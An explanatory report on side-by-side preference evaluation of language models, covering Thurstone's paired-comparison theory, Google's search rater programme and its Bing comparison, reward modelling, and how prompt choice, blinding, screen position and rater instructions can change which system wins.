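# Side-by-side preference evaluation of language model responses: the comparison, the rater's instructions, the reasons given and the release decision

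## What a side-by-side comparison is and where the practice came from

A side-by-side comparison is a test in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often use it to decide whether a new version should replace the old one. The method is much older than language models. A psychologist worked out its theory in the 1920s, and by the 2000s search engine companies were using it to test changes to their results.

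The prompt is the text a user sends to the model, and the response is what the model writes back. The current system is the version now in use, which serves as the baseline, and the candidate is the new version that may replace it. A rater is a person who compares responses, and may be a paid worker, an expert in some subject, or an ordinary user.

### One comparison, from prompt to record

Suppose a tenant has asked a chatbot for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The developer sends this prompt to its current system and to a candidate system. The current system writes four paragraphs, including one on the landlord's legal duties. The candidate writes six lines that describe the fault and ask for a repair date. A rater sees the two emails side by side on a screen, usually without knowing which system wrote which. She chooses the shorter one and types her reason: "I could send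 this as it is."

The developer stores the prompt, both responses, the system that produced each, the side of the screen on which each appeared, the vote and the stated reason. The rater could have voted for a tie if she had found neither email better and the form allowed it. She does not score the emails separately.

Developers can learn little from a single record of this kind, because another tenant, already in a dispute, might have wanted the paragraph on legal duties. They therefore repeat the comparison over many prompts and count the votes.

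This report uses an invented example with plausible figures throughout. A developer compares its current assistant with a candidate on 1,000 prompts. Each system answers each prompt once, and one rater votes once on each pair of answers. The candidate wins 480 comparisons, loses 400 and ties 120. It is ahead, but the current system still wins two comparisons in five. Because each pair gets only one vote, the developer cannot tell from the totals how often a second rater would have chosen differently.

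### Thurstone's paired comparisons

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, asked 266 university students which of two crimes was more serious. He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs, and the students underlined the worse offence in each. He allowed no ties, so a student who thought two offences equally serious still had to underline one, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". The students skipped very few pairs, and he collected some 45,000 judgments.

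Thurstone wanted to measure the distances between items as well as rank them, and he proposed inferring those distances from the size of the majority. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do. To calculate how much further, he needed a theory of why people disagree, which he set out the same year.

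That theory starts from the observation that a person who judges the same pair twice will sometimes give two different answers. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, concluded that the impression an object makes is not fixed. It fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. On any one occasion the judge picks whichever object happens to make the stronger impression. Two objects close together on the scale will often swap places, and two far apart hardly ever will. In symbols:

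S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two objects on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impression of each one fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The term x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the share of judges who chose the first object, so a share of 50% gives zero.

In the simplest case, Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations were uncorrelated and equally large, which makes distance proportional to x₁₂. A 90% majority then gives x₁₂ = 1.28 and a 55% majority gives 0.13, so the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C. The candidate in the invented example won 480 of the 880 votes that were not ties, or 54.5%, which is a small distance by Thurstone's reasoning.

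Thurstone tested the theory by using the scale positions and fluctuations he had estimated to predict the students' votes. He predicted that 83% would rate seduction (then a criminal offence) as worse than forgery, and 82% did. Other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9. In one case, the order on the scale differed from the direct vote. When students compared homicide with rape, 56% called homicide worse, but rape ranked above homicide once Thurstone took every other comparison into account. He thought this might be due to unreliable data. A developer with only two systems doesn't have this problem, because there are no other comparisons to conflict with the direct vote.

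Two of Thurstone's cautions apply rather well to language models. He measured seriousness "as judged", and he granted that the students might be quite wrong by some objective standard. He also saw that moving from one judge to a group required an extra assumption, which is safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features. If half of all raters strongly prefer long answers and the other half strongly dislike them, a long answer and a short one will split the vote evenly and receive the same scale value, although no rater thought them equal.

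Thurstone also gave everyone the same 171 pairs, so his percentages describe how people differ over a fixed question. In the invented example, each of the 1,000 pairs is a new question, so a 48% share of wins mixes differences between raters with differences between prompts. A candidate with that share may be much better at some tasks and worse at others.

### How search engines took up the method

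A search engine company faces a similar decision each time an engineer proposes a new way to rank results. Thomas and Hawking (2006) built a research tool that showed a few result sets in adjacent panels, asked the searcher to judge them and logged what the searcher did. People could use it for searches they needed to make, so they knew what each query was for when they judged the results. The older approach was to score an engine on a test collection, a fixed set of queries and documents that assessors have already judged for relevance. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, found that users' preferences between rankings correlate with such scores, which is some evidence that the two methods measure a common quality.

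Google was using side-by-side displays by 2008. In *Search evaluation at Google*, Huffman (2008) illustrated the evaluation team's work with a deliberately silly proposal to move a page up three places whenever its title begins with the letter T. The engineer who suggests this has several queries for which it does improve the results. Huffman argued that almost any change will help some searches and harm others, so a few good examples don't prove that a change is good overall. The team therefore measured changes on representative samples of queries.

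Even a representative sample can mislead if every query in it counts equally. Huffman described an update that made Google treat more words as synonyms. On a plain sample of the affected queries, the update looked quite positive. The team then gave more weight to queries where the change was likely to matter more to users, such as those where it altered the first three results rather than the ninth and tenth. On that sample, the update had clearly gone too far, making "small" a synonym of "big" in Chinese.

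### Google's testing process

Google's present process begins with a sample of searches, "say, a few hundred" (Sullivan, 2020, *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*), which Google assigns to a group of raters. For each search, a rater in a side-by-side experiment sees one set of results with the proposed change and one without it. The raters then say "which results they prefer and why", according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a public overview of the programme.

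Raters also open every page in the results and grade it on two scales. Page Quality measures how well the page achieves its purpose, and Needs Met measures how useful it is for that search. For the query "carrot cake recipe", Sullivan imagined a rater checking whether the instructions are easy to follow and then looking up whether the author has any cooking credentials.

In 2023 about 16,000 people did this work, in more than 80 languages. Outside vendors employ them, and they must pass a test on Google's rating manual, whose September 2025 edition ran to 182 pages. Google (2026) told the UK's competition regulator in February that the manual defines relevance and that raters test changes against that definition. Under the manual, raters must leave out their own opinions and represent the users of their region. So a "preference" in this system is a trained person's estimate of what other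 people would find useful, rather than the rater's own taste.

Google also runs search quality tests, in which raters grade how well pages answer a query and how trustworthy they are. The company uses the grades as a running benchmark. It combines them for each query and then across a sample of queries into a single "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on court testimony by Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point.

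Live experiments use real users instead of raters. Google switches a feature on for a small share of users, usually starting at 0.1%, and compares them with a control group that does not have it. Analysts look at what people click, how many searches they make, how often they abandon a search and how long they take to click on a result. Engineers and data scientists, along with legal and privacy experts, review the evidence from all these tests before a launch is approved.

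Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives the fullest recent counts, which are for 2023. Rijo was still repeating them in October 2026. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* recorded the 2016 figures, and Sullivan gave those for 2019. The 2022 test counts come from *Google leak*, a blog post by the marketing agency Resoneo, which copied them from Google's site.

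| Year | Search quality tests | Side-by-side experiments | Live experiments | Launches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 130,336 | 18,015 | 9,800 | 1,653 | Search Engine Land |
| 2019 | 383,605 | 62,937 | over 17,000 | about 3,600 | Sullivan |
| 2022 | 894,660 | 148,038 | 13,280 | 4,725 | Resoneo (tests), Google (launches) |
| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 | Google |

Google's side-by-side experiments grew almost sevenfold between 2016 and 2023, while its live experiments less than doubled. If the 2022 figures are right, the growth in raters' work had stopped by then. In 2023 Google ran about 26 side-by-side experiments for every launch. One change may go through many experiments as engineers revise it, so this ratio does not show how many separate proposals Google rejected. For the same reason, Sullivan's comparison of 17,000 live experiments with 3,600 launches does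 not establish his conclusion that only the best improvements get through.

### The same vote can test a model or train one

Google has also applied the method to text written by language models. It reports that it used its rating programme and side-by-side methods before it launched AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025) reported that in November 2025 some users of AI Mode, Google's conversational search, were seeing two responses next to each other with the question "Which response do you prefer?" These users had not passed a test or read a manual, but they knew what they had wanted from the search.

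A user's click on one of the two responses may help evaluate a new version, as Google's message in that case suggested, or it could help train a model. Either way, the stored record would consist of a prompt, two responses and a choice.

The main way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first collects many votes on pairs of responses, often with both responses in a pair written by the same model. It then uses the votes to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training pushes that number up for responses people chose and down for those they rejected. The usual formula is a close relative of Thurstone's, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

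P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%; if A's score is higher by one, it is about 73%. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them without a person needing to look at them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

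Search engines have long used human ratings both to measure their ranking systems and to train them. Sullivan wrote for Google in 2020 that ratings do not directly affect how a page ranks. In 2023 Google repeated that no single rating does so, but added that ratings improve its systems "by giving them positive and negative examples of search results". Rijo notes that court records have since confirmed that rater scores are part of the data used to train the ranking systems. These statements are compatible, because a large pool of grades can help measure and train ranking systems even if one rater's grade does not directly change a page's rank.

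Votes used for training are useful if the model improves after learning from them, even when many of the votes are careless. Votes used for evaluation have to give a fair comparison of two particular versions, and a small bias towards one version can decide the result. A developer that trains the candidate on votes about a set of prompts can no longer use those prompts as a fair test of it. From here on, this report covers evaluation, where the current system and the candidate are both finished and neither changes while the raters vote.

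## Building a fair pair: prompts, responses and hidden identities

In a fair pair, the two responses differ only because different systems wrote them. To build such a pair, the developer has to choose suitable prompts, give both systems the same chance to answer, hide which system wrote each response and decide where on the screen each response goes. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a winner that users would not have chosen.

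### Choosing the prompts

A developer can sample prompts from real use or write them for the comparison. A random sample of real use roughly matches the mix of tasks users bring, so if a third of users' messages ask for help with code, about a third of the prompts will too. It also includes the typos and half-explained requests that people send. But rare tasks barely appear in it. If one message in 500 asks about medication doses, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them, too few to tell whether the candidate has become worse at answering them.

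Developers who build their own prompt set can include as many of these prompts as they want, but the proportions they choose can greatly affect the result. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions and compared it with a baseline on 150 new prompts, 50 written by each of three senior scholars. The new model won 51.3% of all judgments and the baseline won 14.4%; the rest were ties or joint failures. The new model's win rate was 80.0% on one scholar's prompts and 40.7% on another's, which implies about 33% on the third's. The same three people judged every prompt, so differences between judges cannot explain the gap.

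Developers can combine the two approaches by stratifying. They divide prompts into groups, such as kinds of task, and decide how many to take from each. They then reweight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of real use. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the invented example are 600 writing tasks and 400 coding tasks. The candidate's win rate, with each tie counted as half a win, is 60% on writing and 45% on coding, or 54% overall. If coding makes up only 20% of real use, the reweighted win rate is 57%. If coding makes up 70%, the same votes produce a win rate of 49.5%, which puts the candidate slightly behind.

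Stratifying prompts only helps if how often one system beats another varies between the groups. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers who saw two suggestions from different models while they worked. The researchers looked for changes of more than about 17 percentage points in how often one model beat another. Of 90 possible changes, they found 28 when they compared work on websites and servers with algorithm design, but only 6 when they compared Python with other programming languages. Stratifying by programming language would have made little difference, because language had little effect on the votes.

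Apple saw a similar pattern in search engines. According to an Apple presentation that the US Department of Justice (2023) published as a trial exhibit, graders preferred Bing for English-language desktop searches in the US, but favoured Google in other countries and on unusual queries. They had no strong preference on most very common queries, such as "amazon". Apple could therefore have put either engine ahead by choosing which queries to include.

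A clear win on one set of prompts may not carry over to the next. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), assessors compared the same two question-answering systems on two different sets of topics. They favoured one system on 13 of the 17 topics in the first set, but the other system did better in the second. The second group of assessors also had to list the facts a good answer needed before making any comparisons, so the change of topics may not explain the reversal.

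### Generating the two responses

Both systems should receive the same prompt and the same context, including earlier messages, attached files and the user's location if the product supplies it. They should also have the same tools and settings, except for changes that are part of the release. If only the candidate can search the web, its win on a question about today's news is weak evidence that the model is better. But if the candidate will launch with a new search tool, it should have that tool in the test, and the result then applies to the model and the tool together.

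Language models generate text partly at random, so a system can give many different responses to one prompt. Each system should contribute a single response, generated as it would be for a user. Even mild selection distorts the result badly. Suppose the two systems are identical, but an engineer generates five responses from the candidate and keeps the one raters would like best, while the current system contributes only one. Each of the six responses is equally likely to be the best, and five came from the candidate, so the candidate wins about 83% of the time.

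A comparison can easily leave out failed responses. Chi and colleagues showed the user only one model's suggestion when the other model returned nothing. That is sensible in a programmer's editor, but in a release test an empty response should count as a loss, because users would see it as one. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day public comparison of models, had a model write a final answer if its output ended while it was still reasoning. A developer should do this in a test only if the finished product will do it too.

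### How Google's comparison with Bing went wrong

Google had trouble with both context and display when it compared its own desktop results with Bing's. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), from the US government's antitrust case against Google, includes an extract from an internal Google document of July 2020. Google had captured result pages in two ways and got very different results, and the document includes an explanation for the difference.

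The first method was a full-page scrape, in which a program copies whole result pages. Bing did not receive the user's location, "so Google is much better". For a search such as "plumber", Google's page could list local firms while Bing's listed distant ones. The second method used live links. Both engines had the location, but Bing's side showed maps and listings while Google's showed only plain blue links.

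So the scrape showed Bing's results without context, and the live links showed Google's without part of their display. Neither method cleanly measures the gap between the engines. Averaging the two would not help, because there is no reason to think the errors are the same size.

Oard, an expert witness for the government, used the document to argue that Google had overstated its lead over Bing. Google's expert had put that lead at 3.9 points on the 100-point information satisfaction scale in March 2022. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records that Google's lawyer responded by pointing to a report that Google had since fixed its problems with collecting Bing's pages. Oard thought the fix concerned a different problem, but he agreed that he had not calculated how much the missing location would change the 3.9 points. The 2020 document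 is therefore good evidence that capture can distort a comparison, but it reveals little about the size of the error in 2022.

The type of screen may matter too. Google's raters judged pages in their mobile layout. According to the UK competition authority's *Appendix I* on search quality, Google said it had no reason to expect a materially different gap on desktop. But another internal document, from August 2020, reads "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing", and Apple's graders preferred Bing on US desktops. A developer comparing chatbots should show each response as the product would, with working tables, images and links, on the kind of screen its users have.

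### Pairing conversations

Fair pairs are harder to build when the user continues the conversation. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler replies to each of the two emails. She asks for a shorter version of the long one, but after the short one she asks what the law requires of her landlord. From then on, the two systems' responses no longer share a prompt.

One solution is to give both systems the same stored conversation, ending at a message from the user, and have each write only the next response. Raters for *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot responses, saw pairs of this kind. *GLM-Dialog* (2023) extended the idea to live chat. Every chatbot answered each new message, the user picked one response to continue with, and all the chatbots received the resulting history.

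Fixed conversation histories give clean comparisons of single responses, but they don't show how a system deals with its own earlier mistakes. They can also favour one side. If every history comes from the current system, the candidate always has to continue a conversation that it would have handled differently. Taking half of the histories from each system reduces this problem.

The alternative is to let each system hold its own conversation. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), raters read two complete conversations, one from each system, possibly with different people. In *HAL* (2026), a study of how human chatbots seem, participants talked to both systems themselves for at least two turns each and then chose between them. Separate conversations are closer to real use, but the user's messages differ between the two sides. One conversation may go better only because the person asked better questions,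 perhaps after practising on the other system. Each vote also takes longer, so the developer gets fewer votes.

In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) split each of 160 story-writing tasks into five to nine messages and sent the same messages to six models. Each model continued from its own earlier responses. For comparison, they also gave each model the whole task at once. Other language models scored the final stories from 0 to 1 for coherence and for following the instructions.

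All six models did worse over several messages, with Gemma 4 12B keeping 88% of its single-message score and Granite 4 H Tiny only 45%. The ranking of the models did not change, so a single-message test would have been enough to tell which of any two was better. The margin between them would sometimes have been wrong, though. Llama 3.1 8B led Mistral 7B by 0.08 with single messages and by 0.14 over several. A script works for stories because a new requirement makes sense whatever the model has written so far, but it would not work for the tenant, whose second message depends on the first response.

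Fixed histories are probably enough to test a change meant to improve individual answers. If the change affects memory or long tasks, the developer needs to compare at least some whole conversations.

### Hiding which system is which

Raters who know which response came from the new version may favour it because they expect an improvement, or mark it down because they liked the old one. A blind comparison hides which system wrote each response. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes blind comparisons on Compar:IA, a French government site where members of the public compare two models and learn the models' names only after voting.

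Even with the names removed, a response may reveal which model produced it by mentioning the model's name or a feature that only one version has. The developer can search for such phrases and drop the pairs that contain them, but questions like "which model are you?" then need a separate test.

A response's style can reveal its source even when the source is not named. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired real answers from sites such as Quora and Reddit with AI-written answers that they had revised to explain less. Raters did not know the source, but they judged the real answers to be human-written more often than the AI answers. They still preferred the AI's answer in 67.4% of comparisons, so recognising a source does not always mean favouring it.

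Two versions of one assistant usually resemble each other more than a person and a machine do. Even so, people who use the current system every day may recognise its habits, such as heavy use of bold text or lists. Such formatting can also sway votes directly, but the developer cannot remove it without changing what it wants to test. Chi and colleagues revealed both models' names after each vote and showed users a history of their choices, which would help regular users connect a style with a name. A developer with its own raters can avoid making recognition easier by withholding this information. It can also ask the raters, once they have finished, to guess which responses came from the new version. If they are right much more than half the time, the comparison was not really blind.

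Speed can also identify a system, and it may affect the vote directly. According to *BigCodeArena* (2025), which covers a site for comparing AI-written programs, users might prefer a faster response even when it is worse. Chi and colleagues therefore held back the quicker of two suggestions until both were ready, but users were less likely to choose either suggestion the longer they had to wait. The delay also removes speed from the comparison. Users will notice after the release if the candidate takes 20 seconds longer to answer, so the developer has to measure speed separately.

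### Left or right

Some raters tend to choose the response on one side of the screen, perhaps because they read it first. The position effect is the change in a response's chance of winning caused only by where it appears. Developers guard against it by randomly choosing which response goes on which side for each pair, so that raters cannot learn a pattern.

In the invented example, the candidate appeared on the left in half of the 880 votes that were not ties:

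| Candidate's position | Decided votes | Candidate's wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 440 | 260 | 59.1% |
| Right | 440 | 220 | 50.0% |
| Both | 880 | 480 | 54.5% |

Moving the candidate from right to left raises its share by 9 points. The balanced figure is 54.5%, because the candidate appears on each side in half of the pairs. If the developer had always put the candidate on the left, its expected share would have been about 59%, which doubles the margin over an even split. A small imbalance has little effect. If the candidate had been on the left in 53% of the decided votes, the figure would have been 54.8%.

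The developer can also estimate the position effect by adding a term to the logistic formula for paired comparisons. According to *DIAL* (2026), this approach goes back to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. A simple version is:

P(candidate wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + p·s))

Here d is the candidate's advantage in quality, p is the advantage of being on the left, and s is +1 when the candidate is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. For the votes in the table, d and p are both 0.18, so the side of the screen mattered as much as the difference between the systems. Setting s to zero removes the side advantage and gives the candidate 54.6%, almost the same as the simple average.

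Recent measurements of the position effect in people vary widely. Chi and colleagues found that programmers chose the upper of two code suggestions 86% of the time, although the order was random. Convenience may explain part of this, because choosing the upper suggestion required only the Tab key, while choosing the lower one required Shift and Tab together. The researchers doubted that the choice was a reflex, because users took a median of six seconds to choose the upper suggestion, compared with nine for the lower one.

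Random placement stops an effect this large from favouring either system, but it cannot recover the lost information. If the formula above holds and the upper response wins 86% of votes between equal systems, a candidate that would win 54.6% without the position effect will win only about 52%. Most votes then depend on position, and a real improvement is much harder to detect.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that the first response won 49.94% of 137,293 decided votes on Compar:IA. They linked this figure to the balanced way the published dataset was put together, so it may be weak evidence against a position effect. If that process reassigned the labels "A" and "B", the share would be close to 50% however users had voted. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score up to four translations on one screen from 0 to 100, and position made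 very little difference. Scoring each translation, rather than voting for one, may encourage raters to read them all carefully.

The share of votes for one side is a safe measure of position bias only if the better response is equally likely to be on either side. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgments about persuasion, the correct answer came second in most of the items that human annotators saw, so some of their choices of the second option were simply correct. Model judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people, can be tested more directly by showing them each pair in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. A person might remember the first showing, so a developer that wants human judgments in both orders should use a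 different rater for each.

### Comparing a system with itself

Random placement cannot correct a fault that affects one system's responses on whichever side they appear, like the missing location in Google's scrape. To find such faults, the developer can compare the current system with itself. The developer uses the current system to generate two independent responses to each prompt, then handles one as it handles the current system's responses and the other as it handles the candidate's. It mixes these pairs in with the real ones.

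Each process should win about half of the decided votes. If responses from the candidate's process win 56% of a very large number of decided votes, something other than the model is helping them, such as a clearer layout or a tool the other side lacked. Google could have run a similar check by comparing Bing's scraped pages with its live ones. Raters would probably have preferred the live pages, which would have revealed the missing location.

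The same control measures the position effect when neither system is better, and how often raters express a preference between systems that do not differ. In the invented example, raters called 12% of pairs ties. If they also call 12% of the control pairs ties, the low tie rate in the main test is not evidence that they saw a real difference between the systems.

Zouhar and colleagues ran a similar control by including duplicate translations in their test. The two scores a translator gave the same text differed by 8 to 14 points out of 100 on average, depending on how many translations were on the screen. When individual judgments vary this much, a small control is not very informative. Among 100 decided votes between identical systems, chance alone produces a split of 55 to 45 or wider about a third of the time. The developer therefore needs at least several hundred control votes to detect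 a position effect as large as the one in the example.

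## What raters are told to judge and how they answer

To answer "Which response is better?", a rater needs to know who the response is for and what counts as good. Of the two emails about the broken boiler, a tenant in a dispute with her landlord may want the long one, as noted earlier. A housing lawyer might also choose it for its legal content, while an editor might prefer the short one for its style. None of them would be wrong, so the developer has to specify the reader and the criteria before raters vote. The wording of those instructions can decide which system wins.

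### Better for whom

The simplest solution is to ask the person who wrote the prompt. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and chose the answer they would prefer to receive. One answer in each pair drew on personal details the participant had supplied. The researchers wanted to know whether people like personalised answers, so they avoided describing personalisation as desirable.

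Developers often cannot ask the original user which response is better, so a hired rater has to judge on a stranger's behalf. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters read a coding prompt and a description of a person, then judged which of two responses served that person better. The researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion. This instruction focuses the comparison on how well a response suits its reader, but in a release test it could lead raters to prefer a response that suits the reader but contains code that does not run.

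Google's search raters represent the users of their region. For a general assistant, the closest equivalent is the person who wrote the message, going by what the message reveals. Raters will still have to guess at times. If the tenant doesn't mention earlier complaints, assuming there were none is safer than inventing a dispute.

### Better by what standard

Raters can be asked the same question but told to apply different criteria. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) includes a set of prompts for model judges that all end with the question of which response is better. One adds factual correctness and precision to the usual criteria, another adds safety, and a third adds tone and respect. A precise but curt answer about a medication dose could win under the first prompt and lose under the third.

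Researchers also disagree about whether raters should consider formatting. Participants in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, had to pay close attention to both "the content and formatting" of responses. Sencar and colleagues told their scholars to ignore headings and bold text, which appeared on screen as raw symbols. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts comparing long AI-written research reports to consider formatting only if it made a report more coherent or relevant. If a candidate differs from the current system mainly in its use of bullet points, these three instructions could easily produce different results.

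### Detailed rules or the rater's own judgement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) names two ways of instructing raters. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so disagreement shows how people differ. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view that the researchers have written down, so disagreement points to a careless rater or an unclear rule. When the researchers had people label posts as hateful or not, those given detailed rules agreed much more than those asked an open question. This shows that people can apply the same rule, but not that the rule matches what users want.

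In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but had them judge the two separately. In some conversations the crowdworkers chose the more helpful response at each turn, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock would probably lose to an explanation on helpfulness but win on harmlessness.

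Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI gave the labellers who rated InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, written definitions of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*). They told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even then, a much more helpful response could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Because the priorities differed, votes from the two stages should not be pooled.

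A developer that wants to know whether people will like the candidate should lean towards the descriptive approach, while one that wants to know whether the candidate follows a written policy needs the prescriptive approach. Most release tests mix the two, which is reasonable as long as the developer describes the result accurately. A 54% win rate under detailed rules means raters judged the candidate better by the developer's standard slightly more often than not, but users who haven't been given those rules might choose differently.

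### Which criterion comes first

Ranking the criteria helps raters choose when one response is more accurate and the other more complete. Sencar and colleagues gave their scholars six criteria in rough order of priority: factual correctness, consistency with the Islamic framework, faithfulness to the prompt, completeness, quality of reasoning and overall usefulness. They also named some critical errors, such as invented citations, quotations and statistics, that should usually outweigh a response's other strengths. Under these instructions, a scholar would normally choose a less thorough answer with no fabrications over a thorough one with an invented reference.

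Lv and colleagues ranked alignment with the reader's information need first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. They reasoned that a fluent report is of little use if it does not answer the question. Accuracy was not a separate criterion, although raters had to check that citations supported the claims around them. The researchers could leave it out because they had already removed reports with evident factual errors. A developer testing a release has to include accuracy, because users will see the candidate's errors.

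Lv and colleagues gave the four criteria no fixed weights because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. But they also told raters to follow the order of priority whenever the criteria favored different responses. These two choices are in some tension, because trade-offs arise only in those cases. A developer has to decide whether to learn raters' priorities or impose its own.

Criteria can also favour a style of answer. Sencar and colleagues asked raters to judge completeness, and their new model's responses averaged 340 words against 152 for the baseline. Longer responses tended to win. They argued that some of this length was intended, since their framework requires context and explanation, but they could not rule out that raters simply liked longer answers. Lv and colleagues tried to limit this problem by telling raters to count padding and repetition against a report.

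### Different questions, different winners

Researchers can ask about each criterion separately instead of putting the criteria in order. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans for images in response to design briefs. Human raters compared a sample of the plans separately on usefulness, expressiveness and novelty, and a model judge used the same three criteria to rank all 14 models.

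The winner depended on the question. GPT-5.4 ranked first for usefulness and Kimi K2.6 for novelty. On briefs that called for transforming a familiar object, the two models scored as follows, in standard deviations above or below the average model:

| Model | Usefulness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.96 | −0.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.58 | +2.20 |

For this kind of task, a developer would pick GPT-5.4 for usefulness and Kimi K2.6 for novelty. If raters were asked only about overall quality, each would have to decide how much weight to give novelty.

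Luo and colleagues also tested the wording of a single criterion, novelty. Their checklist named the visual clichés that other models had used for the same brief. The researchers replaced these items with generic ones and ran the same model judge on the same pairs. With the specific checklist, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters 20.9 percentage points more often, so the wording changed at least 49 of its votes on the 235 pairs that had a human majority. The human raters had also seen the task's clichés, so some of the extra agreement may come from the judge and the raters having the same list.

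Answers to a narrow question can leave out what matters most to users. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, paired customer service conversations in which they had told the AI agent to behave better or worse on one criterion. Human raters had to judge a sample of these pairs on that criterion alone, even if the agent had failed at its task. In 355 pairs about friendliness, an automatic check of the outcome favoured the agent with the friendlier instructions in 29 pairs, favoured the other agent in 23, and found no difference in 303. A large win on friendliness would therefore be almost no evidence that customers got their problems solved.

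Separate questions are most useful for finding out where a candidate is better or worse. The developer still needs an overall judgement to decide whether to release the candidate, and can get one by asking raters directly or by combining the separate results with weights chosen in advance.

### How to read and what to do with broken items

Lv and colleagues enforced a reading order because they worried that raters would make up their minds after a few paragraphs. The rater first notes what the query asks for, then reads each report in full without comparing them. Next, she rereads them side by side against the four criteria. She then votes and writes one to three sentences giving her main reason. They suggested an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any pair that took less than three.

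Chang and colleagues told their raters that about a minute should be enough and that it "might hurt to think too much". Raters could open the agent's policy documents but did not need them for most pairs. Slow reading catches errors that a quick reader would miss, which is important for a research report or medical advice. But it is less like ordinary use, and 15 minutes would be far too long for two emails about a boiler. The time allowed should depend on the length of the responses and the harm an unnoticed error could do.

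Raters also need a way to report problems with the task. Luo and colleagues provided a flag for truncated responses, ambiguous briefs, translation problems and text that revealed which model wrote it. Raters who flagged a pair were still supposed to vote if they could, and they were not supposed to flag a pair merely because it was difficult. In a release test, a truncation flag lets the developer check whether the model or the test software cut the response off.

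Four sets of published instructions differ as follows:

| Source | Question | Possible answers | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Better overall | A or B | Required | Optional |
| Luo and colleagues | Better on one criterion | A, B or tie | Note to explain a flag | Not requested |
| Chang and colleagues | Better on one criterion | A or B | Not requested | Required |
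| Sencar and colleagues | Better overall | A, B, tie or both fail | Note for exceptional problems | Not requested |

### What each answer scale loses

When raters must choose one response, the results do not show when they saw no difference. Lv and colleagues dropped the tie option because raters in pilot studies used it for borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. They relied on at least three votes per pair to settle these cases. But three raters guessing at random will all agree a quarter of the time, so a unanimous vote does not prove that they saw a difference.

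In the invented example, each pair gets only one vote. Without the tie option, the 120 raters who voted for a tie would have had to guess. If they had split evenly, the candidate would have won 540 to 460, and the developer would not have known that 12% of raters saw no difference. But if unsure raters tend to pick the longer response and the candidate's responses are usually longer, they might split 80 to 40, making the result 560 to 440.

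Chang and colleagues kept the forced choice but asked raters how confident they were, with options for a guess, a leaning and certainty. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was higher on the 41 pairs where all three raters were certain (0.545) than on the other 109 (0.270), so confidence is informative. But it differs from strength of preference, because a rater can be certain that one response is very slightly better.

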